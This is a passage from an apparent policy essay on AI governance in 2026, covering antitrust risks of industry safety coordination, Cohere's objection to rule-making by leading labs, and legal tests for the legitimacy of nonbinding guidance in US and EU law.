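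Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down AI development. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need a waiver, and Sam Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

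A standards body faces less legal risk, but it could still exclude competitors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether safety cooperation needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the antitrust agencies. One warned that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that the law lets agencies weigh safety against lost competition, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

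Too much caution can also do harm, because companies that fear an antitrust lawsuit may not share what they know about dangerous models. Lawfare quotes Anthropic asking for clarity about how laboratories can work together on safety standards. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing law allows more of this cooperation than the debate suggests (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The founders could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. That would be sensible, especially if they had to disclose their membership rules to get the letter.

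Early access to models may also favour some companies over others. Madhavi Singh warns that Project Glasswing, the exclusive group that got early access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds software flaws, could break antitrust law, and she wants regulators to oversee it. Anthropic had a good reason to keep the model from attackers, but a software company in the group could secure its products before a competitor outside it. Under the June executive order, the government helps choose such partners, so officials may also influence which companies get this advantage.

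### Cohere's objection

Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells AI to businesses and governments, has made the most direct attack on the plan. In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published on 13 September, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant American companies writing them while also deciding how fast the technology advances. He calls this arrangement a cartel.

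Gomez compares it to credit ratings. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission designated three firms whose bond ratings would count under its rules, without publishing criteria for how others could qualify. Bond issuers paid for the ratings. Twenty-five years later there were still only three designated firms, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

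The comparison with credit rating firms fits the plan to accredit AI auditors, particularly if developers pay the auditors and the criteria stay private. But more rating firms might not have prevented the financial crisis, because issuers could have shopped around for the most generous one. AI auditing would need auditors who are independent of their clients, as well as a market open to new firms.

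In his other example, carmakers sought a European antitrust exemption on the grounds that cars were complex and safety-critical. The 1985 exemption gave them control over who could sell and service their vehicles. This case is closer to the slowdown proposal, which needs an exemption, than to the standards body, which may not.

Cohere has a commercial interest in the dispute because it offers an alternative to the American laboratories and would gain if they lost influence. In April it agreed to buy Germany's Aleph Alpha, and Fortune (2026) put the value of the combined company at around $20 billion. Still, Cohere doesn't oppose voluntary frameworks in general. It signed the 2023 White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the EU code.

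OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't seem to have replied to Cohere directly. Hassabis had already argued that most of the money would have to come from industry, because large-scale testing needs expensive computing power and world-class staff. The companies' proposals also cover only the most powerful models, so a developer with less capable ones might never have to comply. The companies also asked for federal oversight first. These points address cost and scope reasonably well, but Gomez mainly asked who writes the rules, and under the present plan his competitors still would.

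### Evidence against entrenchment

Lawmakers can protect small firms with thresholds, simpler compliance and lower maximum fines. California's heaviest duties for developers begin at $500 million in annual revenue, where the $2 million framework in the example would cost 0.4% of revenue. The EU's AI Act calls for simpler ways for start-ups to meet the duties on general-purpose models. For many other violations of the Act, the maximum fine is either a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one.

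Guidance can also save a newcomer money. A start-up can download NIST's framework for free, much as financial technology companies used American guidance for banks on models. Without a common standard, a small supplier might have to answer a different safety questionnaire from every customer.

Large firms also disagree about what they want. Meta refused to sign the EU code, and Microsoft and Amazon did not join the September accord. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic wants an agency that can block releases, while Meta rejects reviews before release. Google would let developers certify their own models. Auditors would at first check whether a company had followed its own process.

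Established firms are also divided over open-weight models, which give smaller companies a cheap way to compete. Many of the biggest AI companies signed a letter in July supporting open-weight models, but Anthropic did not (Nichols, 2026, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*). The August framework also exempts these models, according to people familiar with it.

These disagreements show that large firms do not all support rules as a way to keep out small ones, though each firm may still want rules that suit its own business. Meta, for example, apparently drafted the White House accord itself.

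### Why early signatories scored higher on the 2023 pledges

The first seven companies to sign the White House commitments scored well above later signatories. The six top scorers all signed in that first round and all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, so comparing companies by signing round is nearly the same as comparing them by Forum membership.

Resources can't fully explain the gap. Apple is far richer than Anthropic but came last. However, Apple also had much less time after signing. Some of the gap may arise because companies that care about safety are more likely to join a safety association.

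The wording of the questions probably also explains some of the difference in scores. Questions about biological weapons and model weights are more relevant to a frontier developer than to a company like Salesforce, which mainly sells business software. But the leaders didn't write an easy test for themselves, since most of the six top scorers lost points on red-teaming.

Researchers could partly separate these explanations by rescoring the companies only on questions that apply to all of them, such as whether they reward outsiders for finding flaws. The wording would be the likely cause if the gap nearly disappeared, while commitment or resources would be a better explanation if it remained.

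### What researchers could measure next

The EU code's special workshops and the White House's August framework are good evidence that established AI companies have more influence over drafts and see some of them earlier. The claim that this will reduce competition is still only a prediction. No public study seems to show that a voluntary framework has made an AI start-up close, lose customers or spend more than it otherwise would.

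Even a wave of closures would be hard to interpret, because computing power and skilled researchers are expensive with or without a safety standard. The GDPR research suggests that researchers could learn more by recording which AI suppliers several thousand businesses use now, then checking again after the new standards body publishes its first rules. If businesses dropped small suppliers of the models those rules cover, but kept small suppliers of other AI products, the rules would be a likely cause. The body hasn't launched yet, so researchers still have time to collect the baseline.

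## Whether rules made through guidance are legitimate

Officials might have no right to govern through nonbinding frameworks, even if the frameworks never hurt a start-up. Parrillo's interviews showed that firms usually follow a regulator's guidance when they need its approval or goodwill. The officials who wrote the guidance have then in effect made law, although no legislature voted on it and the public may have had no chance to comment. If a firm sues, the court may refuse to hear the case because the guidance doesn't formally require anything.

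Guidance can also harm the people a law protects. If an agency announces that it will read a safety law narrowly, the regulated firms have no reason to sue. Parrillo told Congress in 2018 that this kind of guidance may shut out the people it could harm.

### When American courts treat guidance as a rule

Since 1946, the Administrative Procedure Act has generally required federal agencies to consult the public before making a binding rule. An agency must also respond to important comments, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. The act exempts "general statements of policy", which explain how an agency plans to use its discretion, and "interpretative rules", which explain how it reads the law. Agencies use these exemptions heavily. Parrillo cites estimates that an agency's guidance runs to 20, 40 or even 200 times as many pages as its regulations.

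An agency could abuse the exemptions by writing a rule and calling it guidance. The best-known case about this is *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA*, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in 2000. A 1992 EPA rule required permits for large sources of air pollution to include regular monitoring in some cases. In later guidance, the EPA told state officials, who write most of these permits, when to demand more monitoring. Power companies and industry associations sued. The EPA replied that the guidance wasn't binding and pointed to a disclaimer in the text, which the judges dismissed as boilerplate.

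Holland & Knight (2000), a law firm, told its clients that under the court's test, guidance is binding in practice if the agency bases enforcement on it, or leads companies or state officials to believe that permits will be invalid unless they comply with it. The agency must then put the guidance through public comment. The court found that the EPA's guidance had improperly broadened the 1992 rule and set it aside, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA* (2000). The judges also complained that "Law is made, without notice and comment, without public participation" when agencies keep adding guidance to earlier guidance.

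Later judges have been less willing to consider more than a document's wording. In *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014), the same court dismissed a challenge to EPA guidance on permits for coal mines. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, accepted that applicants might feel pressure to conform, but wrote that the guidance had no legal effect on them, so the court couldn't review it at that stage. He called the law on this question "quite difficult and confused". Parrillo notes that courts look mainly for mandatory words such as "shall" and much less at how rigidly officials apply a document. An agency can therefore improve its chances in court by writing "may" instead, even if its staff treat companies the same as before.

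An AI developer would struggle to use *Appalachian Power* against the 2026 US review framework. The government's June directive against Anthropic relied on export controls and came seven weeks before the framework was finished, so it did not enforce the framework. The Administrative Procedure Act also exempts military and foreign affairs functions from public comment, and government lawyers would probably argue that this exemption covers a review involving the National Security Agency.

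Outsiders would have an even harder time suing. In August 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit by several states over the Trump administration's directives on mail-in ballots. The states had no standing to sue because the disputed sections required nothing of "anyone outside the executive branch" (CyberScoop's *SCOTUS tosses one of two injunctions against Trump USPS mail-in ballot rules* (2026)). The June executive order's section on model review also gives instructions only to federal officials.

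### Threats against speech

In a separate line of cases, courts have considered whether officials used threats to suppress speech. Issuing a formal rule wouldn't solve this problem, since the First Amendment also limits such rules.

The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people's morals. It sent book distributors lists of publications it found objectionable, reminded them that it could recommend prosecution, and gave the lists to local police. A police officer then visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the books. The commission couldn't ban anything or punish anyone, and the state argued that it only gave advice. The Supreme Court ruled that the commission was running a system of informal censorship.

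*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) involved regulatory guidance. In 2018 Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, published letters encouraging banks and insurers to consider how dealing with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group, could hurt their reputations. The NRA alleged that she had privately offered to go easier on the insurance market Lloyd's if it stopped insuring gun groups. A district judge thought companies could interpret her actions as a "veiled threat", but an appeals court considered them only permissible government speech (the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*).

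The Supreme Court unanimously let the NRA's case against Vullo go ahead. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) distinguishes attempts to "convince" from attempts to "coerce". To tell them apart, the justices considered Vullo's wording, her power over the companies, whether the companies saw a threat, and whether she had mentioned consequences. In 2025 the appeals court still dismissed the suit because, in its view, the law in 2018 hadn't been clear enough to hold Vullo personally liable.

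These cases would help an AI developer only if the government were trying to suppress speech. A request to stop a model from criticising the president would probably count as suppressing speech, but a request to stop it from writing malware might not. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether model weights are speech, but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing system. The Cato Institute (2026) worries that officials who review models could punish companies they dislike, and thinks the risk is particularly high for a product that can create expressive content.

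Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how going to court can help a developer and where it falls short. In August 2026 a federal judge called the government's actions against the company "illegal and baseless" (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026). But in September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, made under a different law (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). By then Anthropic had been fighting for months, longer than most developers could wait to release a model.

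### Tim Wu's defence of threats

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, defended informal pressure in *Agency Threats* (2011). By threats he meant warning letters, speeches, private meetings and other ways of telling firms to change their behaviour or face something worse. Wu argued that threats can be better than formal rules when an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear. A rule made too early may lock in a mistake for years, and doing nothing may let a harmful practice become normal. A threat lets the agency act while it is still learning. He thought informal methods were much harder to justify in mature industries.

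AI fits Wu's description about as well as any industry could, because the incidents of 2026 forced developers to revise even their basic methods for containing models.

In *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (2014), Jerry Brito replied that threats let agencies escape the checks that make their power acceptable, including court review. His objection is strongest when an agency threatens something it has no legal power to do. If the agency has that power, a firm can refuse, wait for a formal case, and let a judge decide. Without it, the threat works only because officials can hurt the firm in some other way, and a judge may never consider the original demand.

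Wu's argument also weakens with time. Informal pressure makes sense while officials find out what works, but they should eventually turn what they have learned into a rule or drop the demand. The companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 promised to keep them until regulations covered the same issues. More than three years later, federal law still doesn't cover those issues.

### Challenging soft law in Europe

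The Court of Justice of the European Union can annul an act of an EU institution only if the act is meant to have legal effects. The EU treaties expressly exclude recommendations and opinions from this review. In *Belgium v Commission* (2018), Belgium asked the Court to annul a Commission recommendation on online gambling. The Court refused to consider whether the recommendation was lawful, because the Commission hadn't meant it to bind anyone.

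Nonbinding EU guidance is easier to challenge once a national authority has acted on it, because a national court can then ask the Court of Justice whether the guidance is valid. This happened with the European Banking Authority's guidelines on how banks design and sell their products. France's bank regulator announced that it would follow the guidelines, and the French Banking Federation challenged the announcement in a French court, which asked the Court of Justice whether they were valid. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that nobody could seek the guidelines' annulment directly because they weren't binding, but it answered the French court's question and upheld them.

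The code of practice for general-purpose AI is even harder to challenge in court. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission endorsed it in an opinion, a type of act that the treaties exclude from direct challenge. Signatories accepted it voluntarily, and Meta, which refused to sign, has no duty to follow it. A developer's most realistic option is to wait until the Commission fines it under the AI Act, then argue that the Commission treated the code as law. The Court can cancel or change such a fine.

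Other people have less chance of getting to court. A publisher could sue a developer in a national court for copying its books. If the developer replied that it had followed the code's copyright chapter, the judges could ask the Court of Justice whether the chapter's interpretation of EU law is correct. But a campaigner who thinks the drafters should have kept discrimination on the mandatory list of risks has no obvious case to bring.

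### Why abolishing guidance could make things worse

The main reply to these objections is that an agency without guidance still has power. It would have to decide each case separately, and companies would learn what it wanted only after building a product or receiving a penalty. The lawyer for the American home appliance makers told Parrillo that without guidance they would be "cast adrift". A former official of the Securities and Exchange Commission remembered spending 30 hours a week answering companies' questions by phone. Publishing general guidance was fairer, because the phone answers were inconsistent and companies that didn't call were at a disadvantage.

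Full rulemaking isn't always a practical substitute for guidance. A drug company executive said he would rather know what the FDA was thinking than "wait twenty years" for a rule. If Congress required public comment on all guidance, an agency with limited staff might publish less of it.

The Administrative Conference of the United States, the federal body that commissioned Parrillo's study, tried to keep these benefits while reducing the pressure on firms. In Recommendation 2017-5, it advised agencies not to treat their policy statements as binding and to give people a fair opportunity to argue for another lawful approach. Agencies should state prominently in each document that it isn't binding, and avoid mandatory wording except when describing existing law. They should also consider asking for public comment before or after they adopt a statement, though the Conference didn't want to require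 this every time. The Federal Reserve later quoted the recommendation's statement that policy statements are generally better than rules "for dealing with conditions of uncertainty".

The recommendation leaves agencies a lot of discretion, partly because comment procedures have drawbacks. They take time and may discourage an agency from issuing or updating guidance. They can also make guidance more rigid, because officials who have spent a year collecting and answering comments may think they have already heard every good argument and be less willing to make an exception for the next firm that asks. The FDA already takes comments on drafts of its major guidance, but companies often follow the drafts before they are final. If the agency takes years to finish a draft, those companies follow it all that time without an answer to their objections.

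Publishing guidance takes far fewer resources than holding a consultation on it. In 2019 President Trump ordered agencies to put their guidance in searchable online databases, but President Biden revoked the order in 2021. Publication lets competitors, researchers and legislators see what officials are asking for, though it doesn't by itself give anyone a say in the guidance.

### Four tests of legitimacy

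Four questions are useful for comparing the AI cases. Did a legislature authorise the process? Could people outside the government and the leading companies take part? Can the public read the result? Can someone who objects get an independent body to review it?

| | EU code of practice | US review framework | White House accord of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The AI Act calls for codes | No statute named | A promise needs none |
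| Participation | Nearly 1,000 participants, plus closed workshops for model providers | Three developers commented on a draft | Company executives and the White House |
| Publicity | Drafts and final text public | Text withheld | Text public |
| Means of challenge | Mainly after a fine or through a national court | Possible in theory, but risky for developers | Companies can refuse to sign |

**The EU code** has the strongest claim to legitimacy, mainly because elected legislators decided that it should exist and set the duties it explains. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* reports nearly 1,000 participants. Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by large technology companies, attended the plenary sessions and contributed to all four working groups. It reports that the final code reflects most of its recommendations, but the success of one well-connected organisation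 doesn't show how much influence the other participants had.

The closed workshops with model providers are harder to defend. Companies may have needed privacy to explain how they test and secure their models. But the drafters could have published the changes each company requested, leaving out technical secrets, so that other participants could compare those requests with the next draft.

The US review framework does badly on all four tests. The Federal Register text of the June order cites no statute as authority for it. The government needs little authority to make an offer that developers can safely refuse, but after the action against Anthropic, developers had reason to doubt that they could safely refuse this one.

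Participation was also narrow. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), though an official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies about the next steps. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order directs agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. The essay argues that such arrangements let the leading companies gain legitimacy from the state while keeping out competitors. The order also sets no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to models, and one law firm urged companies to approach the agencies early to improve their chances.

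The administration has fought to keep the text secret. The non-profit Protect Democracy requested it in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that courts "cannot review action they cannot identify" and that excluded companies can't know what they are missing. The group asked only for the procedures, participants and legal basis, not for the classified benchmarks or the threshold.

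On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of them. One is the framework, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The only record about the framework's legal authority is a draft executive order from May. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The last message is from 17 September, so officials were still approving partners weeks after they finished the framework.

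The government's reasons are stronger for some records than for others. It says it drew up the partner lists from companies' confidential customer lists, which could be a good reason to withhold names. For the framework, it cites national security, among other grounds, under an exemption that covers classified information. But in August a White House official had suggested that the framework was unclassified, though the official added that this didn't mean the administration would "broadcast" it. Officials may have classified some or all of it since then. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by early November.

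The White House accord raises fewer legal problems because it is less demanding. A president can invite companies to make a promise, and Microsoft and Amazon seem to have declined without being punished. The public can also read the text. But the people whom an unsafe model might harm had no part in writing it and cannot challenge terms they think are too weak.

Agreements between executives and a president also depend on who has the president's attention. When Trump dropped the first version of his AI order in May, Lawfare concluded that policy can be "personal" and that the White House had no reliable process for settling disagreements about frontier AI. Even an industry that gets a favourable agreement this way can't rely on it, because the next visitor may persuade the president to change it.

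### Leaving the decision to someone else

Some critics have nearly the opposite complaint, that voluntary arrangements give elected bodies an excuse not to legislate. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objects that no federal law governs how companies build, test or release the most powerful models, and that no agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong (*Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*). She wants to require the largest companies to publish and follow safety frameworks and submit to outside audits. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thinks the June order created the basis for a workable system but should have made that system mandatory (*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*).

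Voluntary arrangements make inaction more comfortable for legislators. When voters ask what Washington is doing about AI, a legislator can point to a signed accord instead of voting on a bill that might anger either the companies or their critics. If the accord fails, the legislator can blame the companies or the president.

It is harder to show that voluntary arrangements cause the delay. Congress is divided over AI for other reasons and might have passed nothing even if no company had signed a pledge. California and New York passed laws that built on companies' voluntary frameworks, so these arrangements can also give legislators something to copy.

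Someone can consistently object both to the release of dangerous models without government review and to officials inventing the review procedure in private. Congress could meet both objections with a short law that gave an agency the power to review certain models, limited how long a review could take, required the agency to publish its procedures, and let developers appeal. The benchmarks could stay classified. The agency would still need guidance to explain the details, as the AI Office needs the code, but a developer that disagreed with the guidance could ask a court to decide whether the agency had stayed within the law.
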